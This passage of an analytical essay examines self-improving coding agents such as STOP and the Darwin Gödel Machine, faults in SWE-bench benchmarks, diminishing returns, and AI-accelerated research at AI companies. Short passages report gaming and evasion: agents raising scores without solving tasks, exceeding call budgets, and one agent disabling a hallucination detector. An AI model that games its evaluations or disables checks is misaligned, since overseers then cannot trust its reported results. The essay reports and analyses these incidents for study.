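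That effort is also the best argument in the DGM's favour. Anthropic's scaffold has few parts, but skilled people who knew the model well spent time on it. A loop that reaches the same score without them has automated real work. Reaching that score is not evidence that the loop can go beyond what such people already know. Starting the loop from an agent with Anthropic's two tools would have tested that directly.

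The transfer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also looks less striking beside the model's published score. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's announcements, lists 63.7% for that model without the custom scaffold used earlier. The DGM's best agent scored 59.5% with the same model. Given the different task sets and a standard error of about four points, the two scores are close to level. The starting agent scored 19.0% with the model, almost 45 points below the published score, and the evolved agent recovered about 40 of those points.

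Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a score of 65.4% for a human-built agent whose architecture the company adapted from Anthropic's post. Augment Code used o1 to combine the results of several attempts, much as the DGM's agent has a model choose among candidates. The company is describing its own product, but the result suggests that people starting from the better design reached a similar idea and a somewhat higher score.

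### Scores that rose without the task being done

In some runs of both STOP and the DGM, the measured score rose without any improvement on the task. Zelikman and colleagues noticed this in STOP because the measured "accuracy" exceeded 1,000%, which is impossible. They had initially defined the score incorrectly. In the DGM's experiment on hallucinated tool use, an agent received a perfect score without solving the problem, and the researchers discovered this by reading its code changes.

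The fault in the STOP case was easy to catch only because the score was absurd. A similar fault that raised accuracy from 60% to 75% would have looked like ordinary progress, and an automatic loop would have built on it.

STOP also produced a less obvious kind of false gain. When Zelikman and colleagues limited how often a program could call the model and the scoring function but did not strictly enforce this, most early programs stayed within the limits anyway. But programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver favoured them. Such a program may produce better solutions, but it does so by making more calls, and a reader who saw only the score would attribute the gain to the program's design.

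Held-out tasks might not expose these problems. A faulty scoring formula also gives false results on new tasks, and a program that exceeds its budget on the search tasks will exceed it on the held-out tasks too. To find such problems, someone has to read the code or use a second measure of success that the loop could not exploit.

### Two benchmarks with faulty tasks

A faulty task can produce a wrong score even when the task is held out and the agent doesn't cheat. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024.

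OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One task's tests, for instance, accepted only code containing a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description had not specified, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

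By these figures, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. A perfect programmer might therefore score around 84%. The best reported score was already near that level, having risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

The second problem was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a later Django release that introduced the parameter the tests required.

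All four tasks that OpenAI uses to illustrate this memorisation are among the DGM's 200 tasks. OpenAI tested newer models, so this does not mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had memorised them. The DGM's starting and best agents used the same frozen model, so any answers it had memorised were available to both. Memorisation would make the 20% and 50% scores less trustworthy as measures of programming ability, but it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. The faulty tests also matter little at these scores, because the best agent was far below 84%.

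OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249 (34.1%).

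Some faults make tasks too easy instead of too hard. The engineers named weak tests, which accept an incomplete fix, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. A broken task can therefore raise or lower a score, and the total does not show which.

This complicates the newest comparison of self-improving agents, in which the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE all scored between 85% and 89% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A typical sample of 60 would contain about 18 broken tasks, of which perhaps six would be too easy. Yet the DGM's agents failed only eight tasks on average, fewer than the 12 or so other broken tasks expected. The sample may have been cleaner than most, or the agents may have passed some unfair tests by guessing what was required or because the model had seen the solution. OpenAI found some memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, though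 it was rarer and less complete than in the older benchmark. Differences of one or two tasks between these systems mean very little if several of the 60 are marked wrongly.

### Newer models and better scaffolds

While researchers were evolving scaffolds around frozen models, newer models improved a great deal. Keenable reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 81.42% on SWE-bench Verified, 32 points above the 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). That rise is about as large as the DGM's whole gain, and it started from roughly the DGM's final score.

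Some of the 32-point gain may not come from better models. The scaffold changed between some of these results, Anthropic modified the prompt for the last one, and the newer models may have memorized more of the answers. Progress also slowed near the top, with the last five scores rising by less than nine points in total over nine months, as one would expect on a benchmark with so many faulty tasks.

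The change was faster still on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That 57-point gain is about twice that of any self-improving agent on its 60-task sample, although scaffolds may have changed here too.

Some evaluators test every model in the same simple scaffold to isolate the model's contribution to the score. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs each model in a minimal loop with a shell and no other tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses a plain loop by default, with a shell and an Anthropic-style text editor. The DGM took several generations to build an editor of this kind, which is now ordinary in model testing.

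Newer models also seem to need less scaffolding on these tasks. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent for Claude Sonnet 4 that worked best after its developers removed their custom tools and left only two. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that limiting its agent to a shell and basic tools for reading, writing and editing files barely changed the score with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are companies' accounts of their own agents, but Verdent has no obvious reason to play down the value of its advanced tools. It attributes the result to the benchmark, which it considers too simple for those tools to help.

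Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They note that better models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect advanced tools, external memory and parallel workflows to remain essential for harder tasks, because a model cannot absorb these into its weights. That is plausible for some features, since even a very capable model cannot run a program without access to a shell. It is less clear for others, such as retrying after an empty answer, which a better model may not need.

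The most recent evidence does not settle how much an evolved scaffold can still add. In ELITE's run with Claude Opus 5.5 and an established human-built scaffold, the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. That is a gain of seven tasks, or about 1.5 standard errors, and many of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A better test would run an evolved agent and a minimal one with each new model, on tasks that neither the search nor the models had seen. If the gap between the two agents kept shrinking, the loop would mostly have been compensating for the older models' weaknesses.

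## Whether the returns diminished

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards human-level AI. *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, quotes their main passage. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Their main example was the brain, where evolution has refined each circuit individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. They concluded that the brain is getting harder to understand "as we learn more".

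According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen also applies the complexity brake to attempts to build AI from scratch without copying the brain. AI Impacts objects that he gave too little support for anyone to evaluate these claims, and that evaluating them would require comparable measures of progress over time. Self-improvement loops provide such a measure on a small scale, because successive versions of an agent take the same test. If the brake applies to them, their scores should rise quickly at first and then more slowly.

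Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies that progress may not need understanding, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already considered scanning and thought that a good scan would be of little use unless people also knew how the scanned parts behaved.

A better reply is that search with selection can improve a system without a theory of how it works. Evolution produced the brain this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues likewise needs a test of whether an edit helped, but no explanation of why.

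This reply shows that a search can improve something nobody understands, but not that improvements stay equally easy to find. An edit to a large program with many connected parts can break more things than an edit to a small one, so complexity could slow a search too.

These loops also depend on how well the language model understands code, which never improves in these experiments. Zelikman and colleagues contrast their Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) with earlier analyses of self-improvement, many of which assumed that programs were picked at random. A language model can instead use the goal stated in its prompt. Some of the improvers that OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed in STOP did change random characters or lines of code, but these were very unlikely to work. The more reasonable ones prompted the model to write the changes.

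### How fast the gains shrink

The disagreement can be put in terms of k, the size of each gain relative to the previous one. If the first round gains g, the total after n rounds is

$$G_n = g\,\frac{1-k^n}{1-k}$$

when k is not exactly 1. For k below 1, the total approaches a limit of g/(1 − k).

The complexity brake lowers k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, and self-reference raises it. Suppose each round makes the next gain b times as hard to achieve but makes the improver a times as productive. In the simplest case, k = a/b. If b is 1.5 and the improver never changes, k is 0.67 and a first gain of 10 leads to a total of 30. If each round also makes the improver 1.2 times as productive, k is 0.8 and the total is 50, which is two thirds higher even though returns still diminish throughout.

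The DGM's fixed-editor run, in which the initial agent made all the edits, holds *a* at 1, so it may be better used as a baseline for how quickly gains shrink. If they shrank more slowly in the full DGM, the difference between the two rates would estimate how much self-editing helped.

k is hard to estimate from a few rounds. The table assumes a first gain of 10 and stops after six rounds, the number of generations between the DGM's initial agent and its best one.

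| k | Total after six rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 36.9 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 53.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 60.0 | none |
| 1.05 | 68.0 | none |

If each round's gain is k times the previous one, a loop with k at 0.95 eventually stalls, while one with k at 1.05 keeps accelerating. With a first gain of 10, their totals after six rounds are 53 and 68. The loop with k at 0.95 would also have reached 68 if its first gain had been 12.8, so a larger first gain can hide the difference.

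### Percentages near a ceiling

One way to correct for the 100% limit on benchmark scores is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An agent that solves 20% of tasks solves one for every four it fails, and at 50% it solves one for every one it fails. Going from 20% to 50% quadruples the odds of success, which is a gain of ln 4, or 1.39, in log-odds. Going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds again. Two more gains of the same size would take the agent to 94.1% and then 98.5%. A loop that improved steadily in log-odds would therefore gain 30, 30, 14 and 4 percentage points, and anyone who looked only at the percentages would think it had stalled.

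Log-odds have problems too. They don't measure how much effort a gain took. They stretch the bottom of the scale as well as the top, so a rise from 5% to 20% counts for more than one from 20% to 50%. They also assume that 100% is attainable, which is wrong for a benchmark with faulty tasks. A score of zero has no log-odds, so the conversion can't be used for the Hyperagents runs that began at zero because of the answer format.

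Converting to log-odds does change one comparison from the DGM, between its gains on SWE-bench and on the Polyglot search tasks. These were 30 and 24 percentage points, but they are almost the same in log-odds, at 1.39 and 1.33. The fixed-editor runs gained 0.94 and 0.87 in log-odds, about two thirds of the full DGM's gain on each benchmark and slightly more than their share in percentage points.

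### STOP over a few rounds

Zelikman and colleagues measured progress round by round on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program gets labelled strings of ten 0s and 1s and has to work out the labels of new strings. Each label depends on whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even, but the program isn't told which positions, and a few of the labels it gets are wrong.

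Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 new instances of the puzzle. The starting improver's programs had an average accuracy of about 61%. One to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average across the runs, although the score could fall from one round to the next within a run. They say the score can fall because an improver that is better at improving puzzle programs may be worse at improving itself, and because the model's replies vary.

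Three rounds give only three gains, and therefore two ratios between successive gains, so k would be very uncertain even if the scores were exact. Scores on the puzzle may also have little room to rise. With ten positions there are only 1,024 possible rules, so a fast enough program can try them all. An improver that reliably writes such a program has little left to gain on this puzzle, however good it might be at other tasks.

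Some of the gain did not require self-modification. A fixed loop repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for improvements and built on the best reply until its budget ran out. It scored 64.2%, about three points above the starting improver.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than adding rounds. With GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, a smaller open model, the average score fell as the loop went on. GPT-3.5 started at 65%, higher than GPT-4, but only 12% of its 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Some of its strategies, such as replacing strings at random with a small chance on each line, did little damage to a short puzzle program but ruined the improver's longer code.

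Other GPT-3.5 runs ended up with an improver that returned every program unchanged, including its own code, so the loop could never leave that state. Mixtral declined more gradually because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

All these runs used the same loop, starting program and puzzle, but the average gain was positive with GPT-4 and negative with the other two models. Whether a loop's gains compound therefore depends heavily on the model it uses.

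### The DGM's curve

The best evidence about the DGM's rate of progress is the ancestry of its top-scoring SWE-bench agent. In that lineage, three edits probably came before Agent 24 and three after it.

| Part of the lineage | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent to agent 24 | 20.0% to 40.5% | 20.5 | 1.00 |
| Agent 24 to the best agent | 40.5% to 50.0% | 9.5 | 0.38 |

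The later three edits gained less than half as much as the earlier three. The 100% ceiling does not explain this, since the slowdown is slightly greater when measured in log-odds. Faulty tasks do not explain it either, because even if the highest attainable score were 84%, as OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests, the later gain would be only about 42% of the earlier one on a log-odds scale adjusted to that limit.

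Taken at face value, these figures imply a k of about 0.77 per edit and a score that would level off at about 58% if the run continued indefinitely. I would not put much weight on this extrapolation.

 

The test noise alone is too large for the scores to show that the returns diminished. Each score has a standard error of about three points, and agent 24's score counts twice in the comparison because it ends one part of the lineage and begins the other. The difference between the two gains is 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the results are compatible with gains that did not shrink. The gains were also uneven, since two of the six edits produced agents that scored below their parents.

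Good edits also became rarer. If the agents are numbered in the order the system created them, agent 24 existed by about iteration 24. The first 40 iterations would then account for at least 20.5 of the 30 points, and the last 40 for at most 9.5. One of the dips came at iteration 56, and the best agent descended from the agent created then, so the last three edits took at least 33 iterations.

Part of this slowdown comes from the way the DGM chooses parents. At the first iteration, the initial agent is the only possible parent. Later, a childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, but if the archive holds 30 other agents with an average weight of 0.1, that agent has a 14% chance of being the next parent. Progress along any one lineage slows as the archive grows, even if each edit is as good as before.

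More generally, a curve that tracks the best score so far is hard to interpret because it flattens as each new agent has more predecessors to beat. If a search never improved, and 80 agents got scores drawn independently from the same range, the best score would on average reach a new high 4.3 times in the first 40 iterations, counting the first agent, and 0.7 times in the last 40.

The DGM found its best agent after iteration 56 of 80, so the run had not stalled by then. But even in a search with no improvement at all, the best of 80 agents would come from the last 24 iterations 30% of the time.

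Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-editor run improved in its early iterations and that its gains then "taper off quickly". One would expect this if improved editors help a search keep finding better agents, but a single run is weak evidence. Even if later agents were no better on average than earlier ones, the best agent would come from the first 20 of the 80 iterations a quarter of the time, and the best score would then stay flat for the other 60. The fixed editor also produced fewer working agents than the full DGM, so it had fewer chances to find a better one.

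A more useful curve would show the average score of each batch of new agents, because more attempts alone do not make an average rise or flatten. Zhang and colleagues plot something close to this, the average score of all working agents so far, but that line responds slowly to new agents because it also includes every earlier one.

### Later systems

ELITE, the search without test scores, has the clearest case of a large first gain followed by small ones. In log-odds, its run with a crude starting agent (five accepted changes) and its run with an established scaffold (six) look like this:

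| Starting scaffold and model | Start | After the first change | End | First gain | Average later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| mini-swe-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With the crude agent, later changes gained less than a tenth as much as the first. With the established scaffold, the first change gained one task and the next five gained six in total. The average later change therefore did slightly better than the first, but the difference is too small to show that returns increased.

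In the Hyperagents experiments on mathematics grading, extra iterations and additional self-modification also seem to have made little difference. Frozen editors had gained 0.620 after 50 iterations, while transferred agents that could keep changing their editors had reached only 0.640 after 200, though the set-ups differ.

Larger budgets have not clearly brought larger gains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points with 800 task evaluations and 8.2 points with 8,000. But the two runs used different starting agents and numbers of tasks, and luck was more likely to have inflated the smaller run's score.

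None of these comparisons has many repeats. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) has a much better design for studying progress over time. Claude Opus 5 worked on a program in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Every session began from the code and notes saved by the previous one, and the agent had no other memory. A separate scorer then tested the version from each session on data not used in the work.

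The researchers repeated this ten times for each of six sets of instructions on each of six tasks, for 360 runs in total. The final score is that of the last version, even if an earlier one was better, so it lacks the upward bias of picking the best of many scores. But the loop is only partly self-referential, because the agent can write tools that help in later sessions while its model, main scaffold and instructions stay the same.

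One of the tasks avoids the usual problem with percentages. The agent has to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and it earns one point for each tenfold reduction in the gap between its result and a reference record. Reducing the gap from 10% to 1% therefore earns as much as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%. The scale still has a distant ceiling of seven points.

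Four versions of the instructions asked the agent to follow values from a psychological theory of human values, one said that the agent had no values, and one contained irrelevant text of similar length. The "openness" version told the agent to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones, and the "conservation" version told it the opposite. Across all the tasks, openness did better than the no-values version and conservation did worse. On a programming-contest problem, every run with openness finished above every run with conservation.

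The most useful comparison for judging whether returns diminished is between final scores and averages over whole runs. Liang and colleagues compare groups with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run from one group beats a run from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. On circle packing, runs with "self-transcendence" instructions had a delta of −0.08 against the no-values runs for area under the curve, which reflects the average over the whole run, and +0.56 for final score. They were about level with the no-values runs over the whole period but finished ahead, so their early progress would have been a poor guide to their final scores. The study makes many comparisons, however, and a few differences of this size could arise by chance.

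Across the tasks, Liang and colleagues found that better programs also tended to be larger and more complex, and that scores correlated more closely with size and complexity than with cost, running time or the number of evaluations. The complexity brake requires this buildup of complexity, but the added complexity must also make the next improvement harder, and a correlation between size and score cannot show that.

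### Four causes of a plateau

Scores can level off because they are near the benchmark's maximum, the frozen model has reached its limit, the easy fixes have already been made, or the search is testing the wrong kinds of changes. In the first case, a harder benchmark would reveal hidden progress, whereas getting past the model's limit might require changing its weights.

| Cause | What one would expect to observe |
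|---|---|
| Benchmark ceiling | Later agents beat earlier ones on a harder benchmark, although they score the same on the original |
| Frozen model | The same loop starts to improve again when a better model makes the diagnoses and edits |
| Exhausted easy fixes | The same loop makes only small gains, even in its first rounds, when it starts from a good scaffold |
| Weak search rule | A different way of choosing parents or edits finds better agents with the same model and budget |

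The later systems that scored between 85% and 89% on SWE-bench Pro may plausibly have reached a ceiling, because many of its tasks are faulty. A ceiling is a poor explanation for the DGM's final score of 50.0%, since the evolved agent later solved 59.5% of the same tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A better model can raise a score whether or not the search had stalled, so that result doesn't establish that the frozen model had been holding the DGM back. A sharper test would replace only the model that diagnoses failures and writes edits, and keep the model that takes the benchmark. If scores started rising again, there must have been useful edits that the old model could not find. If they rose only after the benchmark-taking model was replaced, the limit was more likely how well the old one could perform with any scaffold.

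Zhang and colleagues accept that their system is "inherently limited" by its underlying model. The human-built agents that used the same model also solved about half the tasks, which is some evidence of a limit near the DGM's final score. But those agents share much of their design, so they may share its weaknesses too.

There is better evidence that easy fixes run out. ELITE's first change produced most of the improvement when the starting agent was crude, but very little when it was not. The Hyperagents mathematics runs gained about 60 points when they started from zero, but only four when an evolved editor worked on a good human-built grader for 200 iterations.

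Diminishing returns are related to the complexity brake but can occur without it. A loop may begin with a fixed stock of problems and solve the largest first, so later gains would be small even if the code remained just as easy to edit. Under the brake, each solution makes the next one harder to reach. To separate the two, researchers could ask the same editor to add the same feature to the initial agent and to a much-evolved one. If the editor failed more often with the evolved agent, the added complexity would be part of the problem.

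Search rules also matter. The greedy version of the DGM scored about ten points below the full system, and STOP, because it keeps only one improver, could not go back to an earlier one after adopting a version that returned its input unchanged. Liang and colleagues changed only the instructions about how to work, and this produced different final scores. When they let agents revise their own values, the best-performing groups got worse and the worst-performing groups got better, so letting agents edit more of the loop did not reliably raise scores.

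A plateau in one experiment can be misleading. The fixed-editor run stopped at 39.0%, but the full DGM reached 50.0% with the same benchmark, models, starting agent and rule for choosing parents, so none of these could have imposed a hard limit at 39%. The remaining explanations are the weaker editor, the smaller number of working agents and bad luck. Anyone who saw only the fixed-editor curve could have blamed the benchmark, the model or a shortage of useful edits instead.

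### Longer and repeated runs

Eighty iterations of one run are too few to determine k, because the measured gains are uncertain enough to fit both steady progress and a fairly rapid slowdown. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving and eventually overtake the best closed commercial systems. They expect further progress to require better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power.

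Their 150-iteration run on invented tool use cannot answer the question, because its highest score came from an agent that had disabled the detector.

Repeating the experiment would help more than running it once for longer. With ten runs, the standard error that testing adds to the comparison between early and late gains would fall from about 8 points to 2.6, although differences between the runs would add to that. Ten SWE-bench runs would cost about $220,000 at the original price, but the DGM has since become far cheaper to run. Ren, Rong and colleagues paid about $45 for a run of roughly 25 self-modifications with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the same cost per modification, ten runs of 80 would cost around $1,400. Ten more runs of the fixed-editor version would roughly double the bill and show whether self-editing slows the decline in gains. Both versions should start from a good scaffold, so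 that fixing obvious faults does not dominate the early gains, and the researchers should score every generation on tasks that the search never uses.

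## AI used to build AI inside companies

AI companies use their models to help train the next ones, so their improvement loop changes the model's weights, which STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) leave fixed. Evidence from companies covers real research, including the steps that have to wait for people or computing power. But nobody has run this loop as an experiment, so there is no control like the DGM run in which the agent making the edits stayed fixed. Most of the figures are also self-reported by the companies.

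### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the most promising ones. Gemini's training uses a kernel, a small routine that runs very often, to multiply large matrices. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to split this multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

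These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the benefit of speeding up one part of a process depends on that part's share of the total time.

Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and that the agent simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. The company says tuning a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by experts.

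The loop is only partial because training a Gemini model 1% faster does not make it better at finding the next kernel. The saved computing time helps AlphaEvolve find more only if Google uses it to train a better model or search more, and 1% more computing power does little for either. None of the listed gains changes AlphaEvolve's own search procedure.

People also choose what to improve. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at DeepMind, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces whose speed matters most. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer has to supply the instructions, the first version of the code and the program that scores the results.

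In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers typically did a small run first, investigated why results on held-out data were worse than the scores the search had optimised, and fixed the problem before starting a larger run.

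### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calls this level of automation AL4, which still involves human supervision. The company used its own models to rate the work.

The 26% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If the figure refers to working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

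*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports results from a test that asks Claude to make a piece of training code run faster. The speed-up Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. This is strong evidence that the models have become better at optimising code. It does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast, because AI companies have already tuned their production code heavily, and that code is only one part of training a model.

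The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much the starting point matters. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The models made only small contributions. METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain, mostly because they spent so much time on failed ideas.

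OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI output per day at the company's public prices. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. These figures measure agent use, which can rise without a matching rise in results. Willison (2026), a programmer who read the values off OpenAI's chart, puts daily use at about $50 in April and $150 in June, with little further change until it began to rise steeply in late July. He guesses that it rose because staff had gained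 access to a new model.

Task results are more informative. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier and excluding cases where the classifier was uncertain. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

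### From more output to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) worked out what this would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, one standard economic formula gives

$$8^{0.5}=2.83$$

so researchers would be 2.83 times as productive. Other formulas gave values between 2.33 and 2.91. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, which may be wrong if AI writes longer code. Anthropic itself told readers that the eightfold figure overstates the gain, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck there.

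Asking staff how much AI helps them is not much better. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made them 3 times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were that AI had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

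Controlled trials outside AI companies give more modest results. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a later trial, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the later trial probably understates the benefit because it missed developers and tasks for which AI may help most.

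In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic raised the estimate to about 1.7 times in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

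METR published the most thorough outside assessment on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

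This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Unlike a percentage score, the index has no fixed maximum, so it can track progress for longer. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI had not doubled the pace, although the uncertainty is large enough that it might have. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, however, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

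The 80% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Ruling out compute leaves other possible causes, such as an unusually good idea about training or a larger staff. METR also warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning in detail, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

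A company could get better evidence of its newest model's effect by giving the model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. The comparison would probably still understate the effect, because the teams share code and discoveries, so those without the model would benefit from it too.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three quantities:

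1. **How much extra research effort improves algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that a given level of ability needs a third as much training compute. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
2. **How much a more capable model adds to research effort.** This is the least certain of the three, and the calculation leaves it open as r, the proportional increase in effort for each additional ECI point.
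3. **How much better algorithms improve the model.** In Epoch's data, 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the multiplier 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if

$$1\times r\times 6.5>1$$

which requires r to be above about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By the same measure, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time is worth less than a tenth of a point.

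To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no overall benefit when the older model came out, and that it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

$$r=\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true value lower still. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they expect r to be rising.

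With r at 0.087, the product of the three quantities is 0.56. This product plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k. One point of progress leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. A loop of this strength is too weak to sustain itself, but if outside inputs keep growing as before, it would eventually make a company's progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

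The table shows how much the result depends on two of the inputs. A twofold productivity gain is the top of the range for value in METR's survey, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, covering all stages of training, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Yearly growth in efficiency | Feedback (k) | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
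| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| 2 times | 10 times | 0.59 | 2.4 times as fast |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 | keeps accelerating |

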